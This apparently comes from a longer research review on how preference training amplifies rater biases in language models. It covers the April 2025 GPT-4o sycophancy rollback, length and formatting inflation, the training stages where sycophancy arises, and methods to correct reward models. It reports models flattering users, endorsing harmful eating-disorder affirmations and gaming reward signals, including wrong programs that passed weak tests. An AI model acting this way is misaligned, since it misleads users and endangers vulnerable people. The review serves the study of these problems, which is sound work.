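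### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

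Users had noticed that the model praised and encouraged nearly anything. In his lecture on over-optimization, Lambert describes a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, to which the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

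OpenAI published its explanation in two parts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 with more about the training and testing.

#### The reward signals

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and sets a weight for each. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy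 in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers.

Lambert thinks the rating signal overpowered the others. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI made in its early assessment, where it attributed the sycophancy to the combination of changes. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

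#### The tests before release

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model's skills and behavior generally looked good. In A/B tests, where a small share of users received the new version, people seemed to like it. Some experts who tried the model by hand felt its behavior was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive test results over the experts' impressions and released the update.

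The A/B tests could hardly have caught the problem. OpenAI says it uses them to measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The thumbs ratings were also the new reward signal, so a policy that had learned to please the people who give them would do well in both training and the test. In terms of the checkpoint test, OpenAI measured approval and some kinds of accuracy, but not how often users approved of wrong or harmful answers.

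Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to let interested users test models early and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to revise how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, and to adjust training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

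#### A small bias or a large one

The episode is good evidence that a reward learned partly from approval can produce a more sycophantic model that users approve of, at a company with far more resources than any of the academic experiments had. We can't tell from it how small the bias was, because OpenAI did not publish how much more often users gave a thumbs-up to agreeable answers, the weights of its signals, or the strength of its training.

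Either a small or a large bias could have produced the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that an answer endorsing a false belief scored 0.5 lower than a correction on the primary signal and 0.12 higher on the rating signal. The combined reward would favor the false answer only if the rating signal had more than about four times the primary signal's weight. But these raters had written the prompts themselves, which raised the advantage of agreement to 0.53 in the earlier rent-control example. At 0.53, roughly equal weights would be enough. The larger bias seems more likely, because it doesn't require a company to give a new, experimental signal several times the weight of its main one.

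### Longer and more formatted answers

Length is the best-documented case of a rater preference that grows in trained models. Users on Chatbot Arena tend to favor longer answers, which look more thorough and trustworthy, and Lambert considers length the easiest surface feature to over-optimize. Some models trained to win automated comparisons became so long-winded that the developers of two popular tests, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for length. In April 2024, before these corrections were common, one model with only seven billion parameters appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but it didn't outperform GPT-4 in real use.

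More recent studies have measured individual steps of the process. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalized training with human and simulated users, found that models fine-tuned on preferences wrote first replies 71 characters (about a dozen words) longer than those of models without this training. Over a whole conversation, the difference grew to 297 characters. Users preferred the fine-tuned models, but much of that advantage disappeared when the analysis controlled for length.

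The source of the labels also affects answer length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), models trained on GPT-4o's judgments wrote answers about 200 characters longer than models trained with a simpler rule, which treats the answer from the larger of two models as the better one. The researchers attribute this to AI judges' preference for longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured such a preference in AI judges of medical answers. Among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. In a second dataset of conversations, the difference was between 1.66 and 3 places.

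Other data suggest a much weaker preference for length. *PIKA* (2025) had a reward model choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers averaged only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. The reward model picked the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, versus 20% by chance. The researchers reasonably conclude that length doesn't dominate the reward model's decisions.

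A preference that decides few comparisons can still shift the average. If the correlation of 0.31 also held among answers to the same prompt, and both quantities followed a bell curve, best-of-16 selection would lengthen answers by 0.31 × 1.77, or about 0.55 standard deviations. Training on the winners could repeat this shift. If the winners were again 7.5% longer in each round, and the policy learned to match their length, answers would be 44% longer after five rounds. Real answers would probably soon stop growing, since raters get tired of reading and reward models learn to penalize padding.

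Formatting changes in a similar way. Lambert compared three open models' answers to the same 16 prompts before and after preference training. Before training, the models tended to write a single block of prose. Afterwards, they gave much the same facts but started with a definition, followed by headings and numbered lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that raters' preference for lists was well above a three-point effect.

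Meta's Llama 4 is an extreme example. When Meta launched the models in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for one of them, Maverick. The version on the leaderboard was experimental and tuned for the site's voters, and it gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released under the same name was more restrained and later ranked far lower. Meta hasn't isolated the effect of style, so some of the gap may have other causes.

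It is less clear whether any of this makes answers worse. A longer answer can contain more information, and headings help people find what they need. Once *PRISM-X* accounted for length, users' ratings depended most on how specific an answer was, which sounds like a real quality. Lambert also points out that many people liked Llama 3 for being more succinct than its rivals, and that preference training improved Tülu 3 at mathematics and coding as well as chat. The evidence on length therefore shows that optimization spreads a common preference through a policy's answers, but only sometimes shows that this harms them. No published study follows length from a measured effect on individual judgments to a trained policy under known optimization pressure.

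### Sycophancy that was there before preference training

The argument about small biases would matter less if models learned sycophancy from something other than RLHF, and early evidence suggested they did. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al.) found that sycophancy rose mainly with model size. More RLHF training had no consistent effect in the largest models, and in models with 22 billion parameters sycophancy fell with more RLHF. Many readers still took the paper's graph of sycophancy as proof that RLHF was the cause. A model trained only to predict text may agree with users because people often write and read more text that shares their opinions.

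The early result also has weaknesses. The base model (the version before any later training) was among the least sycophantic of the largest models, so RLHF may still have some effect. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the finding that base models are sycophantic also failed to replicate on OpenAI's base models.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models with three to eight billion parameters, whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage of training. The first test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after the user objected with up to four increasingly forceful arguments. The second measured how often models adopted the user's stated opinion. The third used requests for advice, and an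 AI judge recorded whether the model protected the user's self-image, for instance by accepting a questionable premise.

| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Adopts the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
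| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average change was only about +0.3 points. Supervised training on example answers had a much larger effect, especially on opinions and advice. OLMo 3's tendency to adopt the user's opinion also rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a stage after preference training, where a program, rather than raters, checks the answers.

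Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data evoked it. In two of the three models, supervised and preference training data evoked it about equally on average, but there was far more supervised data. They caution that this is only suggestive, and recommend starting to address sycophancy in the earlier stages of training.

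The findings are strong evidence against the common claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They are weaker evidence against the amplification of small biases, because human raters didn't choose the winning answers in the preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, so a persuasive effect on raters had little chance to enter the data. Human preferences may also enter through supervised training, since developers use example answers written by existing models, many of which had already been through RLHF.

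Percentages near 100% also understate changes. When Tülu 3's score for adopting opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, its odds of agreeing with the user doubled. A bias of 0.12 would produce this change at an effective b of about 6, which is modest optimization pressure.

#### Why the tests disagree

The same OLMo 3 model gave a very different result in the experiment by Blank and colleagues, where the rate at which it gave in to an objection more than doubled during preference training. In that experiment, the user objected only once, and the results are averages over 11 objections of varying forcefulness. Yang and colleagues had an AI model write up to four escalating rebuttals, the last of which cited sources, and OLMo 3 already gave in to these 60.5% of the time before preference training.

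*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, which examined 13 checkpoints, offers a more general explanation. How often a model changes its answer depends on how far an objection moves it and how confident it was beforehand, and post-training changes the model's confidence much more than it changes the effect of the objection. Suppose an objection lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 2. A model that was 90% sure would still favor that answer, at 55%, but one that was 70% sure would drop to 24% and switch. The second model would look more sycophantic even though the objection moved both by the same amount. A checkpoint test of sycophancy should therefore record the model's confidence before the objection as well as its final answer.

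The kind of pressure matters too. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), a study of 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, cites work that distinguishes agreeing with an opinion in the prompt from dropping a correct answer when the user simply objects. The second behavior was largely absent from the base models the researchers could measure, and appeared after later training. If that is right, both camps are describing a real effect, because models learn from ordinary text to echo opinions but mostly learn to back down in conversation afterwards.

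### Persuasiveness at successive training stages

The studies of sycophancy measure how models behave, but not whether their answers change anyone's mind. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's arguments persuade people in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They started with an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that had already been modified to refuse fewer requests. It still declined to write persuasive text, so they first trained it on pages from conspiracy websites, which removed the remaining refusals. They then gave it supervised training on persuasive arguments. Finally, they applied a variant of DPO to pairs of arguments for the same claim, in which the winner had changed readers' ratings by over two points more than the loser.

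The 835 American participants each saw texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and gave their opinion before and after reading each text. One group read neutral texts, three groups read texts from the model at successive stages, and one read texts by GPT-4. All the models used information about the reader to tailor the text.

| Source of the texts | Average change in opinion |
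|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| After training on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| After supervised training on arguments | 0.178 |
| After preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Supervised training on arguments made the texts clearly more persuasive, by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference training added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. This agrees with the small gains that Hackenburg and colleagues found for leading models when a reward model selected the most persuasive replies. The preference training result also tests more directly whether optimizing for persuasion makes a model more persuasive, because the comparisons recorded how far each argument had moved people.

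However, the experiment could have missed a considerable effect. Based on the standard deviations and group sizes, the 95% interval for the gain from preference training is about −0.05 to 0.06, compared with a gain of 0.076 from the previous stage. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if it was about as large as 0.076. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't preregister their analysis, and that finding no significant difference doesn't establish that the two models are equally persuasive.

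The preference training may also have added little because its pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the supervised training, so the model had already learned from them. The researchers chose the training settings by asking an AI judge whether the output was coherent, not whether it was persuasive, so the optimization pressure may have been weak. GPT-4 also did no better than neutral text, even with instructions to persuade and details about each reader. But in the much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a short message from a comparable model clearly moved opinions.

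## Reducing the bias: corrections and what they cost

A developer whose tests find a persuasive bias can correct it in the rating procedure, in the reward model, during optimization, or by choosing a different training signal. A correction to the ratings carries through to every later stage, but it takes the most human time and has the least experimental support.

### Changing how raters choose

The rating procedure seems to affect even the direction of the bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compares datasets collected in different ways. In hh-rlhf, crowdworkers played the part of a user. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four answers. Raters often favored the more validating answer in the first two datasets and often penalized it in Community Alignment. The datasets also differ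 in their people, topics and answers, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of the procedure made the difference.

Developers could have people rate only answers to prompts they did not write. Shapira and colleagues predict the effect of this change but have not tested it. In the invented rent-control example, it cuts the advantage of agreement from 13 points to 3. At b = 10, training would then multiply the odds of agreement by about 3.3 instead of about 200. However, the developer would have to replace free ratings from users with paid ones, and the paid raters can't tell whether an answer solved the user's actual problem.

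Raters could also check facts before they choose. Suppose a false but confident answer wins 53% of comparisons when nobody checks it and always loses when a check exposes the error. If checks expose the error in a fraction k of comparisons, the answer wins (1 − k) × 53% of them.

| Comparisons in which a check exposes the error | Win rate of the false answer | Its reward advantage |
|---|---|---|
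| 0% | 53% | 0.12 |
| 6% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 42% | −0.31 |
| 50% | 26.5% | −1.02 |

Because persuasion has a ceiling, checks need to expose the error in only 6% of comparisons to cancel the false answer's advantage. If the false answer won 70% of unchecked comparisons, they would need to expose it in 29%.

Longer answers weaken fact-checking. A rater who has time to check two of an answer's ten claims will find a single false one only 20% of the time, and a policy can always lower that chance by adding claims. Fact-checking also helps only if the reward model can learn from the result. If a rater finds an error with a search engine, the evidence isn't in the answer, and a reward model that sees only the answer may treat the label as noise. The developer can avoid this by giving the reward model the same evidence. Showing the reward model the reading passages helped for the same reason in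 the rerun of Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Experts can judge claims that lay raters can't check. Strong preferences take few labels to learn. If experts reject unjustified assurance 80% of the time, the reward model needs about 22 informative comparisons to learn the direction of their preference, compared with 2,200 for a three-point bias. Learning which drug doses are wrong takes far more, because the model must learn each fact separately. Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to send them only the prompts where lay raters are weakest. In the earlier example, dissenters had to supply 41% of the judgments on health questions to cancel the bias there. If health questions make up a tenth of the prompts, that is about 4% of all labels. The experts' own tastes, such as a liking for technical language, would then carry extra weight on those questions.

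### Retraining on pairs that the biased answer loses

A developer can train an already biased reward model further on new comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features on which their reward models and human raters disagreed. They took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the same winner. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the rewritten pairs from pulling the model too far from normal data.

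After retraining, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 32.5% of controlled pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and the raters chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

The effect varied widely by feature. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the original reward models already chose flattery less often than people did.

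This method can easily overcorrect, because the feature loses in every added pair. If raters choose an assured tone in 53% of the informative comparisons, adding 6% more pairs in which it loses brings its win rate to 50%. Doubling the number of pairs this way brings it to 26.5%, a reward penalty of about 1.0. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because the rewritten answer had already lost on other grounds and the reward model can attribute part of the loss to those. A developer should still add the pairs in small batches and repeat the matched-pair test after each batch.

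Human choices are also the standard of success in this experiment, so closing the gap between the reward model and its raters removes only the bias it added. To remove a bias the raters share, the developer has to overrule them.

### Editing the reward model directly

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected reward models without retraining them. They wrote pairs of texts that differed in one feature and recorded the model's internal activity on each text. They averaged the activity separately for the two sides of the pairs, and the difference between the averages gave a direction that represents the feature. They then subtracted the activity along that direction before the model computed its score.

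Their test of uncertainty resembles the used-car example. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and left others direct. When the correct answer began with this phrase, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, the models tended to prefer direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they ranked incorrectly.

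The correction also worked when the reward was used to select from 64 candidate answers to each math problem. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% at most.

The same correction did not work well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models ranked correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models then sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. The models seem to represent agreement together with useful information, so subtracting one direction can't separate them.

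Removing too much can also damage a model that started with little bias. In the best-calibrated of the five, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at full strength but stayed at 0.35 at half strength. Attempts to fix length bias during training have also overshot. Several recent reward models trained on data that developers had curated against a preference for long answers sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

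*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from a list of written criteria, each with its own weight, which makes the reward easier to inspect. The researchers fitted the weights to the preferences of an AI judge that was following a constitution, a document of principles for the model's behavior. Sycophancy received a positive weight although the constitution discourages it. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could require undesirable behaviors to have a weight of zero or less. The corrected reward depended less on whether a user had said they liked or disliked a text. The list also protects against unlisted biases, since a reward model has less capacity to learn something it has no criterion for. But a judge who likes an assured tone may also rate assured answers as more accurate, and the reward would then favor that tone through the accuracy criterion.

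### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap between an AI judge and people. It uses many comparisons labeled only by the judge and a small set labeled by both the judge and people. In each training step, the method calculates how the model should change according to the judge's labels on each set and the human labels on the small set. The difference between the judge-based and human-based changes on the small set estimates the judge's bias, and a weight, *a*, determines how much of that bias to remove.

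Removing all of it (a = 1) makes the step depend heavily on the few human labels, which are noisy. If B is the size of the judge's bias, n the number of human labels and S the variance in those labels that the judge's labels don't account for, the best weight is approximately

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

and a fraction 1 − a of the bias remains. To see what that means for a small bias, treat the quantity being estimated as a simple win rate, with S = 0.25, the variance of a coin flip:

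| Judge's bias | Human labels | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 100 | 2.2 points |
| 3 points | 2,200 | 0.3 points |
| 30 points | 100 | 0.8 points |

With 100 human labels, the method removes nearly all of a large bias but leaves most of a small one, because removing the small one would add more error from noise than it would eliminate. This is sensible for average accuracy, but later optimization can enlarge the kind of small, consistent bias that remains. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant in which the leftover bias shrinks toward zero as training continues.

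One test of ABC-Align used human labels for 1% of the data and simulated a judge by flipping 20% of the remaining labels at random. A reward model trained with ABC-Align predicted 77% of held-out choices, compared with 70% for the next-best method and 64% for training on the human labels alone. When real, weaker reward models whose errors were concentrated on style replaced the simulated judge, ABC-Align gained three to seven points over the next-best method. It also gained five points when the judge was an untrained model that agreed with people only half the time. Random labels contain no information about preferences, so some of the reported advantage probably comes from something other than the judge's labels.

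ABC-Align treats the human labels as correct, so it could reduce the AI judges' strong bias toward flattery but would leave any such bias that people share.

### Penalizing agreement during optimization

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty from its score during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that stops training from making them more common when the user holds a false belief:

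penalty = max(0, (1/b) × ln(M₁ / M₀))

M₁ is the average of exp(b × r) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If agreement adds exactly 0.12 to otherwise similar answers, the penalty is 0.12 at any b. In the earlier example, where one agreeing answer in twenty was terrible, the penalty is zero under very weak pressure, 0.07 at b = 1 and about 0.115 at b = 10. A developer who changes the strength of training therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

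The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking among agreeing answers or among corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the policy trained with the penalty is closest in KL divergence to the one that training would have produced without it.

The penalty only prevents an increase. In the test by Yang and colleagues, OLMo 3 already adopted users' opinions about 80% of the time before preference training, and a correction of this kind would not lower that rate.

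The developer also needs to know which users hold false beliefs and which answers endorse them. An AI judge, a small trained classifier or a reading of the model's internal activity could detect agreement, but Shapira and colleagues warn that an answer can endorse a belief by what it includes and leaves out. Suppose 10% of the starting policy's answers agree, the detector misses a fifth of them, and the penalty is 0.12. The missed answers keep their full advantage. At b = 10, agreement rises to 14% of answers, compared with 27% without the penalty. At b = 50 it rises to 90%, and nearly all of it comes from answers the detector misses.

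Nobody has tested the minimal penalty in a full training run. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. They leave to future work whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the other benefits of training than a cruder one.

#### A stronger KL penalty

A stronger KL penalty needs no detector, because it holds back every change at once. Suppose 10% of the starting policy's answers have better content, worth 1.0, and an independent 10% have an assured tone, worth 0.12. The ideal policy then gives these shares:

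| b | Answers with the better content | Answers with an assured tone |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 27% |
| 5 | 94% | 17% |
| 3 | 69% | 14% |
| 1 | 23% | 11% |

Lowering b from 25 to 10 removes most of the excess assurance with almost no loss in content. Lowering it from 5 to 1 removes six more points of assurance but loses 71 points of better content. A stronger penalty is therefore a good first step if the developer has trained well past the point where quality stopped improving, but a poor one if quality is still rising. The penalty also can't distinguish a large persuasive bias from a real improvement of the same size.

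### Replacing the rater with a check

A test or a proof checker replaces the rater only for the part of the task it covers, and it can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues treat a reward that favors wrong answers in this setting as a fault in the check's specification. In one such case, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only the two easiest tests, and the trained policy wrote wrong programs that human evaluators accepted more often.

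Checking answers can help even if it covers only some of the prompts. Frankel and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on grade-school math, checking the answers to some prompts and scoring the rest with a noisy reward model. Accuracy on new problems rose from 72.1% with checks on 5% of the prompts to 75.2% with checks on 30%.

In 2026, the tasks developers can check reliably are still mainly those with a known answer or a formal standard, such as mathematics, code with good tests, formal proofs and puzzles. People or AI models must still judge advice, summaries, explanations, creative writing, emotional support, answers to political questions and decisions about when to refuse a request. Fein and colleagues, whose experiments mostly use checkable questions, point out that many important open-ended tasks are hard to verify. A written rubric makes the judgment more orderly, but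 a judge still decides whether the answer meets each item.

Many tasks can be only partly checked. A test can show that a program works but not that a colleague could maintain it, and an answer key can confirm a diagnosis but not whether the patient will understand it. For these tasks, a developer can check correctness first and have raters compare only the answers that pass. A persuasive tone can then still decide between two correct answers, but it can't make a wrong one win. But the checks don't undo habits that the policy already has, and OLMo 3's tendency to adopt users' opinions grew during training with such checks.

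### Features that nobody has named

A developer has to know which feature to correct before writing counterfactual pairs, finding a direction in the model's activity or building an agreement detector. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), a typical example, corrects five style biases, using measures the researchers defined in advance, such as the number of characters for length. A persuasive habit that isn't on such a list stays in the reward.

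Several methods now search for the features automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a tool that finds shortcuts in labeled text. On RewardBench 2, it recovered the known effects of length and formatting without being told to look for them. In the math section, it found that the preferred answers were distinguished by a teacher-like opening rather than by correctness. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) uses language models to propose features that help predict raters' choices. For the SHP dataset, "conveys surprise or unexpectedness", which few developers would have thought to list, had a larger weight than being longer and more detailed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six potential mechanisms, some of which may make an answer look more complete or credible without improving it, and then retrained three reward models to counter them. All three did better on two tests of bias and kept most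 of their general ability.

Some biases are hard to describe even after a search has found them. Fein and colleagues measured how much more typical each answer was of one language model's writing than of the other models'. The rewards correlated with this measure at around 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 for some models, but there is no single phrase or format to remove. Other biases have a cause outside the text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that sycophancy is a relation between a prompt and an answer, whereas the bias they study begins with the rater's condition, so a search for agreeable answers could miss it.

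Optimization makes an unnamed feature easier to find. If training at b = 10 raises the share of answers with the feature from 10% to 27%, about 80 answers from before training and 80 from after are enough to detect the increase, while detecting the preference in the ratings takes 2,200 comparisons. A tool that tests 10,000 candidate features and allows for false alarms needs about 300 answers from each checkpoint. A developer can therefore search the policy's answers for features that became more common during training, then run a matched-pair test on each one. The test will show whether raters prefer the feature, but on a task with no way to check answers, someone still has to decide whether that preference is justified.
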